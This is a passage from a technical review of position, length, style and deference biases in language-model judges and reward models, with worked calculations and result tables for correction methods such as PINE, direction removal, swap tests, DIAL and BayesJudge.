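Suppose a judge's prompt contains answer X and then answer Y. The model processes X without any information about Y, so only its representation of Y can include a comparison of the two, for example that Y leaves out a step that X includes. The verdict comes at the end of the prompt, where the model can draw on both answers, but by then it has processed them under different conditions, which depend on their order.

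Order also enters the model through the position encoding, which represents where each token is in the sequence. The most common kind, rotary position embedding, tends to weaken attention to distant tokens, which would favour the answer closest to the verdict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that order can enter a standard network only through these two components, because all the others compute the same result wherever a token is.

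They tested this with a method called PINE, which changes both the attention and the positions and needs no retraining. Each answer can attend to the other, while attention within an answer still runs from left to right to preserve word order. When the model updates an answer, it treats that answer as the last one. When it produces the verdict, it treats the answer it attends to more as the nearer one. If every layer works this way, the output is provably the same for both orders.

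The table shows how often two judges picked the better answer on the reasoning questions of RewardBench. For the middle row, the researchers blocked attention between the answers and kept the normal position encoding.

| Attention between the two answers | Llama-3-8B, better answer first | Llama-3-8B, better answer second | Qwen1.5-7B, better answer first | Qwen1.5-7B, better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
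| Second answer to first only (normal) | 80.3% | 66.0% | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| None | 43.7% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 44.1% |
| Both directions (PINE) | 73.4% | 73.4% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

Cutting attention between the answers reversed Llama's preference from the first slot to the second. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that left-to-right attention favours earlier text and rotary embedding favours later text. Qwen's results do not fit it, because its first-slot advantage grew from 8 to 17 points. Both models also became much less accurate, so a judge seems to need this attention to compare the answers.

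Left-to-right attention makes an order effect possible, but the direction and size of the effect must depend on what a model learned in training, because models from the same family can favour different slots. On the full benchmark, Qwen1.5-4B picked the better answer 29.5% of the time when it came first and 76.6% when it came second. Qwen1.5-110B picked it 87.2% of the time when it came first and 75.7% when it came second.

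The reported gains in accuracy are less convincing than the proof. Wang and colleagues compare PINE with a run in which the order was random. Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% on the reasoning questions in that run, lower than it scored with either fixed order. A random order should score about as well as the average of the two fixed orders, which is 73.2%. PINE gains less than half a point over that average for this model. Across all nine models, it gains an average of 3.6 points over the fixed-order average, about half the 7.1 points it gains over the random order. PINE also roughly doubles the time a judgement takes.

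Frohmann and colleagues found that PINE's attention change did not transfer to grading search passages. They applied it to Qwen3-4B, which graded 20 passages in each prompt. On one set of web queries, ranking quality (nDCG@10) fell by 0.122, and 11 more pairs in 100 changed order when the passages were shuffled. Grading one passage at a time worked as well as before, so the problem came from the attention between passages. The proof does not guarantee stability here, because shuffling 100 passages also changes which ones share a prompt and which number each one carries.

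Their controls on ordinary attention are also evidence against a simple preference for early slots. When they forced passages into particular slots, early slots had no consistent advantage and ranking quality did not dip in the middle on any of 18 collections. Ranking quality was 0.370 when the candidates ran from strongest to weakest, 0.347 in the reverse order and 0.415 in random order. Random order may do best because it mixes strong and weak passages in each prompt.

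Some of the instability comes from the placeholder grades in the scoring template. Changing them from 0 to 3 raised the share of pairs that switched order from 29.8% to 38.6%, with the same model and passages.

### From human votes to longer answers

The usual explanation of length bias is that people tend to vote for longer answers, a reward model trained on those votes learns the preference, and a language model trained on the reward model's scores learns to write longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al.) documents this last step, from reward model scores to longer answers.

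Training can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that reproduces their votes gives the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 more reward. Reinforcement learning usually balances reward against staying close to the starting model, and at the optimum

odds of the longer answer after training = odds before training × e^(0.41/c),

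where c is the strength of the pull towards the starting model. If c = 0.1 and the starting model wrote long and short answers equally often, the trained model writes the longer one about 98% of the time.

Training on a reward that favours length explains why models write long answers. The same training may also make them prefer long answers when they judge, but this is a conjecture, because writing and judging are different tasks. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on a reward that favours length and one on a reward that doesn't, and compare them as judges.

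### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, intervened on the internal activations of five reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, the activation vector h, and computes the reward from it. To find the part related to length, the researchers took the average vector for long correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then removed from each vector its component along p:

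h′ = h − (p·h) p.

If the reward is a linear function of the activations, r = w·h + b, the new reward is

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h).

Suppose w·p is −0.5, and a long answer has a component of 4 along p while a concise one has a component of 1. The direction then lowers the long answer's reward by 2 points and the concise one's by 0.5, so removing it raises the long answer's reward by 1.5 points relative to the concise one's.

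For each school mathematics problem in the test, the reward model compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words) or a verbose rewrite (477 words). The table shows how often the correct answer got the higher reward, before and after the researchers removed the direction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
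| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

The four newer models penalised verbose correct answers. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing the direction recovered most of the lost accuracy and left accuracy on concise answers almost unchanged. The older DeBERTa model rewarded length, and removing the direction lowered its accuracy on verbose answers to about chance. This is the right outcome, because the model could not tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length.

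These changes show that the direction contributes to the bias. The direction may represent more than length, because the instruction for the verbose rewrites also asked for added explanation and context. The method also doesn't show how the model acquired the direction.

The training pipeline seems to affect verbosity bias more than the base model does, although one pair of pipelines is limited evidence. The three Skywork models went through the same pipeline but started from different base models, and verbosity lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 13.9 points. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both started from Llama 3.1 8B but went through different pipelines, and verbosity lowered their accuracy by 7.5 and 25.0 points, respectively. According to Fein and colleagues, the developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove a preference for long answers and overcorrected.

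The 2026 language model judges also penalise padding, and overcorrection would explain that too. But this is a guess, because the reward models have at most 8 billion parameters and give scores instead of written verdicts.

Outside the mathematics problems, the same newer models still gave longer answers higher rewards on average. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length was between 0.27 and 0.47, and removing the direction raised it slightly. This may be because the longer answers there are better. A model's rewards can therefore correlate positively with length even if the model penalises an answer for being made longer.

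Removing directions did not noticeably damage the reward models overall. Removing the length direction lowered their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Biases that one direction does not capture

The same method worked well on hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the five reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. Removing the hedging direction brought the penalty to within 4 points of zero for each model.

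Removing the direction worked less evenly on position. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so position here means the place of the correct option in a list inside the question. With a free-form list of mathematics options, DeBERTa's accuracy differed by 37 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, and removing the direction reduced this gap to 9 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap only fell from 24 points to 19.

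The method reduced both harmful and helpful agreement with the user. On questions they would otherwise get right, the five models followed a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced this from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions. But on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The formula for r′ shows that if agreeing with a user moves the activations the same way whether the user is right or wrong, removing that direction removes both effects.

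The reward models also favoured the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

Inheritance from a parent model does not explain this pattern. Skywork-Qwen-8B correlated at only 0.06 with the style of its parent, Qwen3-8B, and AllenAI-Llama-8B correlated at 0.11 with the style of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suspect the preference data, which contain many answers from these model families. The correlations would also be positive if Qwen2.5 wrote in a style common to good answers, and the test does not rule this out.

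### Steering a model away from authority

Mammen and colleagues looked for a direction in models' activations behind deference to experts. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions in each of three fields, in styles ranging from a professor's to a high-school student's, without naming the supposed writer. They used the average difference in activations between the most and least expert styles as a steering vector, which they subtracted while the models answered questions that included a wrong hint from a named expert.

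On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, a wrong hint attributed to a physician had cut Olmo-3.1-32B's accuracy from 40.9% to 14.6%, for instance. Subtracting the vector moved accuracy back towards the level without a hint in the models plotted, though the researchers show this only in a chart. Adding the vector made hints from less expert people more persuasive. The vector came from writing style, while the only sign of expertise in the hints was a job title, so the researchers conclude that the models use one internal representation of expertise for both.

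That conclusion needs two more controls. One is a test with correct hints, because the plotted test covers only wrong ones, and accuracy would also recover if the vector made a model ignore all hints. The other is subtracting a random vector of the same size, which would show whether the direction matters. The models were answering exam questions, so the result may not hold for a judge that compares two answers.

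### A base model and the judges built on it

In the rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, a claimed majority changed 26 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, compared with 6 for their parent, Qwen3.8-27B. The retraining may have made the two decision models more likely to follow such claims. Or the parent may have the same tendency, which writing an explanation before its verdict counteracts.

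Asking Qwen3.8-27B for only the letter and reading its probabilities would help separate these explanations. If this parent model also changed about 26 verdicts, retraining would be an unlikely cause.

Other results only indirectly support the idea that writing an explanation protects a judge from bias. The models that readily followed physicians' hints also answered without writing an explanation. But judges that could use tools and write long explanations still abandoned correct verdicts when a note cited an expert.

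No one has tested an internal explanation for the 2026 judges' strong penalties on emotional tone and invented citations, or for the 2025 judges' preference for markdown. The penalties could come from overcorrected training data, the prompt's warnings against bias, or a real loss of quality in the altered answers. Qwen3.8-27B shows both penalties, and researchers could probably apply the direction-removal method to it too, since other developers could retrain it.

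## Judging in both orders and estimating the order effect

An operator who cannot change a judge's internals can still cancel most of its position bias by having the judge compare every pair in both orders (the swap test) and combining the two verdicts. There are two common ways to combine them. One is the tie rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The operator accepts a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. The other way is to average each answer's scores or probabilities over the two orders and pick the answer with the higher mean.

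Suppose a judge gives X 8 points and Y 7 when X comes first, but X 6 points and Y 8 when Y comes first. The tie rule records a tie because the winner changes with the order. Averaging gives X 7 points and Y 7.5, so Y wins. If the judge returns only the winner, each answer has one win, so averaging also gives a tie.

### Solving for the order effect

In the model of position bias used for close pairs, the log-odds that the judge picks X are Δ + β when X comes first and Δ − β when it comes second. Calling these two values L₁ and L₂,

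Δ = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 and β = (L₁ − L₂) / 2.

Suppose X wins 70% of the time when shown first and 54% when shown second. Then L₁ = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847 and L₂ = ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.160, so Δ = 0.504 and β = 0.343. Without the order effect, X would win σ(0.504) = 62% of the time. The 70% win rate alone would give only the sum Δ + β = 0.847, not the separate values of Δ and β.

In the version of the model that Zhang and colleagues use, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities doesn't depend on the tie option. A judge that picks X 56% of the time, Y 24% and a tie 20% has log-odds of ln(56/24), which is again 0.847.

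The formulas need probabilities, which typed decision models return. An ordinary judge returns a single verdict, and one win out of one gives infinite log-odds, so researchers have to pool many pairs. *The Format is the Filter* instead applies the same half-sum and half-difference to verdicts on a five-step scale from +2 to −2. For the DeepSeek judge, this gives an average preference of 0.52 steps for the fixed reference answer and 0.33 steps for the second slot. The limits of the scale distort such estimates. Suppose a judge favours an answer by 2 steps and the first slot by 1. When that answer comes first, its score should be 3 but is recorded as 2, and when it comes second, its score is 1. The formulas then return preferences of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 1.

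### What judging twice gains

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested averaging on the 80 questions that Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT had both answered. Three of the researchers labelled every pair, and their majority label served as the reference. The table shows how often each judge matched the reference.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, explanation afterwards | 52.7% | 44.4% |
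| Explanation first | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, average of three samples | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, average of six samples | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The methods in the last two rows cost the same, so comparing them isolates the effect of balancing the order. Balancing adds 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or one to three questions out of 80. Most of the total improvement came from asking for the explanation first and averaging several samples.

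Wang and colleagues also used the swapped verdicts to decide which pairs to send to people. They computed the entropy of the six verdicts on each pair, which is 0 when all six agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two outcomes. Sending the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy to human annotators raised GPT-4's agreement to 73.8%. If the human verdicts on those 16 pairs were the reference labels themselves, as the description suggests, all 16 were automatically counted as correct. Since the number of correct pairs rose by nine, GPT-4 would have been right on only seven of the 16, no better than chance.

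Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities of typed decision models over both orders on their 439 pairs from public preference data.

| Model | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy with both orders averaged | Change in points (95% interval) | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77.7% | 78.9% | +1.2 (−0.6 to +3.2) | 90% |
| Kev | 64.7% | 64.5% | −0.2 (−3.0 to +2.5) | 81% |
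| Tev1 | 65.6% | 69.5% | +3.8 (+0.6 to +7.2) | 75% |
| Solar Decide | 66.7% | 69.0% | +2.4 (−0.6 to +5.4) | 75% |
| D1 | 75.2% | 77.3% | +2.2 (−0.3 to +4.7) | 87% |
| Perplexity Decider | 74.9% | 75.2% | +0.2 (−1.6 to +2.1) | 92% |
| Clef | 75.2% | 77.0% | +1.8 (−0.7 to +4.6) | 86% |
| Clef Flash | 64.9% | 67.2% | +2.3 (−0.5 to +5.0) | 81% |

Averaging the two orders doubled the number of judge calls, and only Tev1's gain is clearly larger than zero. Small gains are expected, because a single judgment per pair, with answer order balanced across pairs, is already right on about half of the pairs whose verdict flips. Averaging can therefore gain at most half the share of pairs that flip. Tev1 flips on 25% of pairs and gained 3.8 points, so its averaged verdict was right on about 65% of the flipped pairs. Kev's averaged verdict was right on about 49% of its flipped pairs, so its probabilities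 on those pairs carried no useful information once the order effect cancelled out.

The correction can still be useful despite this small gain. The better answer came first in half of these items, so the errors from position bias largely cancelled in the average accuracy. They would not cancel in a benchmark that always shows one model first.

The median language model judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict as a typed decision model, so judging every pair in both orders with a typed decision model is still about 18 times cheaper than judging each pair once with the language model. The case for doubling the cost is weaker for language model judges, because swapping the answers changed at most 6 of their verdicts per 100 beyond chance, and removing that order effect could correct at most about 3 per 100.

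A judge that grades one answer at a time has no second answer to swap, but its rubric still lists the score options in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) averages scores over different orders of those options. Random orders worked about as well as exactly balanced ones, and averaging over about three orders gave most of the available gain.

### Splitting and interleaving the answers

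Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, tried to make the judge itself less sensitive to order. Their system, PORTIA, cuts each answer into three parts at sentence boundaries, or at suitable points in the syntax if the answer contains code. The prompt then alternates between the two answers, part by part, so that matching passages appear close together.

PORTIA splits each answer into parts of roughly equal length and asks the judge to compare the answers in both orders. If the verdicts agree, it returns the winner. If not, it moves the cuts to maximize the word overlap between matching parts and asks in both orders again. If the verdicts still disagree, it returns no verdict. The second round means PORTIA can take more judge calls than a plain swap.

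Li and colleagues tested six judges on 640 pairs of answers, with three kinds of verdict. For four of the judges, the table shows the share of pairs with the same result in both orders, before and after PORTIA.

| Judge | Names the better answer | Scores both answers | Gives one score on a scale from first to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% → 97.0% | 92.8% → 98.0% | 61.5% → 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.1% → 88.6% | 39.2% → 54.8% | 78.9% → 98.6% |
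| Claude 2 | 28.3% → 83.3% | 47.3% → 65.2% | 50.6% → 94.8% |
| Qwen | 63.1% → 78.1% | 52.7% → 71.1% | 8.1% → 9.4% |

Part of the improvement comes simply from having a second attempt. A judge that chose between two answers at random would give the same verdict in both orders for half of the pairs on the first attempt and for half of the rest on the second, reaching 75% consistency. Interleaving also failed where the preference for one position was strongest. On the single scale, Qwen favoured the second answer in over 90% of cases with or without PORTIA.

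Agreement with people is better evidence. Five experts compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 to 80 questions. With PORTIA, GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts' majority rose from 55% to 63.75%, above the 60% that GPT-4 reached without it. Claude 2's agreement rose from 6.25% to 47.5%, but the starting figure is so low that inconsistent verdicts almost certainly counted as disagreements. If so, much of the rise comes from having more verdicts to compare. All of these judges date from 2023, so the figures do not show whether interleaving would help the judges of 2026.

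### Pairs on which the two orders disagree

The tie rule produces no winner when the judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found such conflicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B. With the Llama model, an operator would run 2,240 prompts and get a usable winner on at most 267 pairs.

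A very high share of reversed pairs also helps with diagnosis. A judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p, independently in each order, reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, it reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than one half. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of judges from several model families, found that 55.4% of all pairs changed winner with the order, which random variation around stable preferences can't explain. For the Gemma judge, a model like the second implies that about 88% of choices followed the first position, in which case it would reverse on about 79% of pairs.

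Counting a reversed pair as half a win for each answer removes the effect of position but also makes real preferences look weaker. Suppose X wins 35 of 50 pairs with stable verdicts, and another 50 pairs flip. X's win rate is then 60% over all 100 pairs, although it is 70% over the stable ones. Leaving out the flipped pairs restores the 70%, but it limits the sample to the clearest comparisons and, in a panel, gives more weight to the judges that flip least. *Who Judges Matters* reports that Qwen contributes many more stable pairs than Gemma.

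*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, bases its ranking only on order-stable pairs, in which the same side wins in both orders. It separately reports order-sensitive pairs, in which the winner reverses or either order gives a tie. The benchmark also treats the two verdicts on a pair as one observation. Counting them as two independent observations would double the apparent sample and make the confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of up to about 1.4.

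Whether a tie loses useful information depends on the pair. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish three kinds of ties: those between equivalent answers, those on pairs that people also find hard to separate, and those on pairs where people agree that one answer is better. They developed the distinction for ties caused by anti-bias instructions, but it applies equally to ties produced by the tie rule. Only the third kind discards information that the judge should have supplied, and identifying it requires human labels.

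### Estimating order effects for many judges

When the same models meet in many comparisons, an operator can estimate β from all the verdicts together instead of correcting each pair. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this for several judges at once. For judge k and models i and j, they assume

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = s_ki − s_kj + a × b_k,

where s is a model's strength in the eyes of that judge, b_k is the judge's own order effect, and a is 1 if model i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second.

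This set-up can separate the order effect from the strengths even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose X wins 70% of its comparisons with Y, Y wins 60% with Z, and Z wins 45% with X, and the first-named model is always shown first. Adding the three log-odds cancels the strengths and leaves 3β = 0.847 + 0.405 − 0.201 = 1.052, so the order effect β is about 0.35. Cai and colleagues prove that such a loop of comparisons is enough, provided that the order terms around it don't cancel. If a benchmark compares every model only with one fixed baseline, and always shows the baseline second, it contains no loops, so its order effect can't be estimated from any amount of data.

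Cai and colleagues subtract the order effect rather than averaging the probabilities because averaging distorts large effects. With Δ = 2 and β = 2, X wins 98% of the time when first and 50% when second. The average is 74%, while the order-free rate is 88%. In this model, averaging always gives the right winner but pulls win rates towards one half. The averaged rates also don't fit a single set of strengths. If the strengths of X, Y and Z are spaced one unit apart and β = 2, the averaged log-odds are 0.45 for each neighbouring pair, which sum to 0.90, but 1.05 for X against Z.

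DIAL is also meant to bring the corrected verdicts closer to human preferences. It extracts the ranking direction that the judges share and, in its simplest form, assumes that the models' strengths according to human preferences are a multiple of it. Human votes then have to determine only that multiple instead of a separate strength for each model. With 20 models and 200 human comparisons, the expected excess log loss per comparison is roughly 19/400 for a fit to the human votes alone and 1/400 for a fit that also uses the judges' shared direction.

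This advantage depends on the assumption that people and judges share a direction. If the assumption costs 0.01 in log loss per comparison, the judges' help is worthwhile up to about 900 human comparisons and harmful beyond that. DIAL therefore minimises

human loss + λ × judge loss,

and chooses the weight λ by estimating how well each candidate value predicts a human vote that the fit has not seen.

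The researchers collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, with every comparison judged in both orders. To test DIAL's correction, they then discarded most of the swapped verdicts for five order-sensitive judges, so that only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the reverse order, and added eight artificial judges that choose by position alone. A fit that pooled all verdicts regardless of order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes, while DIAL stayed stable on all three benchmarks.

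DIAL's rankings on Chatbot Arena also agreed well with the held-out human ranking when only a few human votes were available. With fewer than 800 votes, fitting human votes alone sometimes failed to give finite strengths, as happens, for example, when a model has won or lost every comparison. Where all methods worked, a simpler baseline came within 0.013 of DIAL in Kendall's τ and slightly surpassed it at 3,200 votes. The baseline's judge scores had already been corrected for the order effect, so the comparison provides little evidence about the correction's value.

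DIAL assumes that a judge adds the same order effect to every pair, does not model ties, and pools all human voters. Cai and colleagues leave richer models of position, ties and differences between people to future work.

### Updating the estimate with every new verdict

BayesJudge, the method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates the same kind of order effect but updates it as verdicts arrive. It allows ties and also models the human raters' mistakes. For each comparison, the chances that the judge picks X, a tie or Y are proportional to

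e^(θ + β), e^τ and e^(−θ − β) when X comes first,

and β changes sign when X comes second. Here τ describes how ambiguous the pair is, and θ and β are half as large as Δ and β in the formulas above. Each human rater has a table of probabilities for reporting each label when the underlying verdict is X, a tie or Y. The method starts from the assumption that raters are usually right, then revises its estimates after every comparison. Its output is a probability for each verdict instead of a single label.

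The raters must be able to declare ties. If they have to choose a side, a 50% split could mean that everyone finds the two answers equal or that people disagree strongly about them, and collecting more forced choices would not show which.

On 1,000 simulated comparisons with two raters and two judges, BayesJudge estimated β at 0.01 for the judge with no position bias and 1.40 for the biased one. At β = 1.40, a judge would pick the first of two equally good answers about 94% of the time, leaving ties aside. Ignoring position bias lowered the probability that the model gave to new labels by a factor of about 1.7 on average, while ignoring the raters' errors had little effect. The simulation used the model's own assumptions, so the test shows that the estimation works but not that real judges behave this way.

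The results on SummEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, are less clear. The researchers predicted each human rater's labels from the other raters and the judge's swapped verdicts.

| Evidence used | Accuracy for three experts | Accuracy for five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other raters and the judge | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| Judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Other raters only | 43.7% | 68.9% |

Adding the judge made the predictions much better for experts and much worse for crowdworkers. GPT-4o-mini's judgments seem closer to the experts' standards, so removing its order effect did not make it a neutral measure of what people prefer. BayesJudge's probabilities were more useful for flagging contentious comparisons, as human raters disagreed more where the probabilities were less certain (Spearman correlation 0.40).

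### Effects that survive the swap

Averaging over both orders cancels the order effect exactly only if being first helps both answers equally. Suppose it adds 0.6 to the log-odds of an answer with citations and 0.2 to those of a plain one, and let Δ be the log-odds in favour of the answer with citations when order has no effect. These log-odds become Δ + 0.6 when that answer comes first and Δ − 0.2 when it comes second. The average is Δ + 0.2, so the answer with citations keeps an advantage of 0.2 that comes only from position. Zhao and colleagues looked for this kind of interaction in Claude and DeepSeek judges, using pairs of identical answers as a control to separate it from a general preference for one position.

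An order effect that varies between pairs but is the same for both answers does less harm, because it still cancels within each pair. However, a single estimate of β for the whole judge will overcorrect some pairs and undercorrect others. This matters for DIAL and BayesJudge, because the small GPT and Ministral judges that compared school texts favoured opposite slots on different collections.

Judging in both orders does not remove the judge's reaction to length, formatting, tone or citations, because these features stay with the answer when it changes places. If γ is the judge's reaction to such a feature in X, the log-odds for X are Δ + γ + β in one order and Δ + γ − β in the other. Averaging them gives Δ + γ, which removes β but keeps γ. The answer in the first example wins 62% of the time once the order effect is removed. With the padding penalty of 1.7 estimated for the median judge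 of 2026, it would win only 23%, even if the operator balanced the two orders perfectly.

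## Instructions, rubrics and training meant to reduce the biases

Besides judging in both orders, developers have tried to reduce a judge's biases with warnings in the prompt, rubrics, written reasoning, panels of several models and special training, listed roughly from least to most expensive.

A remedy can make a judge agree with people more often without reducing any of its biases. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 30 of 100 pairs, 10 because it wrongly prefers markdown and 20 because it misreads the content. A prompt that halves the misreadings raises agreement from 70% to 80%, but the judge still makes the 10 markdown errors.

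### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore order or length. In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 and ChatGPT to ignore order, but swapping the answers still often changed the result. In 2025, Wang, Zhang and Choi used ranking prompts that included instructions to avoid position bias and not be influenced by length, but GPT-4o favoured earlier answers on all three of their datasets. In October 2026, all eight typed decision models in the rerun by Lukassen and colleagues still had a position bias, despite an instruction to ignore the order.

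To correct its bias, a judge would need to know which slot it favours and how strongly. A warning doesn't provide this information, and both can change from task to task. The order effect also arises partly because the model processes the answers one after the other, which a warning does not change. Typed decision models are further limited because they write nothing, so they have no step in which to weigh the answers again. This explanation is plausible but untested.

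These studies show that warnings do not remove the bias, but none of them ran the same judge on the same pairs with and without the warning, so a warning may still reduce it. A warning may also make a judge overcorrect. The language model judges of 2026, whose prompt warns against favouring length, penalise padding. Zhao, Wang and Chen studied anti-bias instructions because such instructions can produce ties on pairs where one answer is better.

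Soumik recommends either telling judges to ignore formatting or removing it before they see the answers, but he tested neither. Removing it would stop a judge from rewarding it, but would also discard any real help a numbered list gives readers.

### Nine ways of running a judge

Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges from 2024 and 2025: a minimal prompt, judging in both orders with the tie rule, a majority vote over three runs of one judge, a vote among models from different companies, a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer in the prompt, and two combinations. The rubric asks for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but the judge gives its verdict separately and does not have to follow them. The cheaper combination puts the rubric and the reasoning in one prompt and sends it in both orders.

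His main results cover five of the nine. The table shows how often each judge's verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) matched the human label on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
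| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combination added 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the differences between strategies could be due to chance, although 400 comparisons are too few to detect gains below 4 or 5 points. The rubric alone changed agreement by at most about 2 points for any judge.

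Soumik tested 20 pairings of judge and strategy, so a few would look significant by chance. He reports in some places that three gains survive a correction for this and in others that two do. The combination's gains for Claude and Flash survive either way. Claude's gain from reasoning alone survives in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004, against a threshold of about 0.003). Llama's gain of 4.5 points does not survive in either.

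Part of the improvement probably comes from ties. People called 97 of the 400 comparisons ties, so a judge that never called a tie could match at most 303 of their labels (76%). With the minimal prompt, every judge except Claude called ties on only 3–4% of comparisons. The combination records a tie whenever the two orders disagree, which raised Flash's ties from 17 to 65, and some of its 30 additional matches may be ties that agree with people's only by chance. Claude started with 98 ties but still agreed with people least, so many of its ties were probably on pairs that people didn't call ties. Reasoning reduced Claude's ties to 14.

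Soumik's counts do not support his further claim that the combined prompt makes verdicts steadier when the answers trade places. He cites the fall in Claude's ties from 131 with a plain swap to 50 with the combination. But Claude already declared 98 ties in a single order with the minimal prompt and 14 with reasoning, so judging in the second order added about 33 ties in the plain swap and 36 in the combination. For both Gemini models and Llama, the combination produced more ties than the plain swap, for example 80 against 67 for Llama. These judges therefore seem to have changed their verdicts with the order at least as often as before.

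The results look different on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
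| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

A tie always counts as wrong here, so the tie rule can only lower a judge's score. Llama lost 13 points with the combination, which includes that rule. Reasoning alone did not lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark, and Soumik recommends it as the default for untested judges.

### Agreement rose while the biases stayed

The combination that improved Claude's agreement most did not make Claude less biased. On Soumik's pairs with the same content in markdown and prose, Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the expansion pairs, every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer answer more with the combination than with the minimal prompt. Each change is based on 50 or 100 comparisons, so the small ones may be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that better agreement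 came from weaker biases.

Step-by-step reasoning without the rubric reduced style bias more. It lowered the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A judge that scores 0.49 and declares no ties still picks markdown in about three out of four pairs. Reasoning also gave GPT-4o a preference for longer answers, and Soumik found no strategy that reduced length bias in every judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed the markdown score by at most 0.06.

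### Written reasoning and extreme order effects

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared judges that wrote a short explanation before the verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. They measured how far the probability assigned to each answer moved when the answers swapped positions, using both the average shift and the average squared shift. Squaring gives large shifts more weight. If the probability moves by 1 in 9 of 100 pairs and the rest don't change, both averages are 0.09. If it moves by 0.3 in 30 of 100 pairs and the rest don't change, the average shift is still 0.09, but the average squared shift is 0.027.

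| Judge on MT-Bench pairs | Average shift, with explanation | Average shift, verdict only | Average square, with explanation | Average square, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
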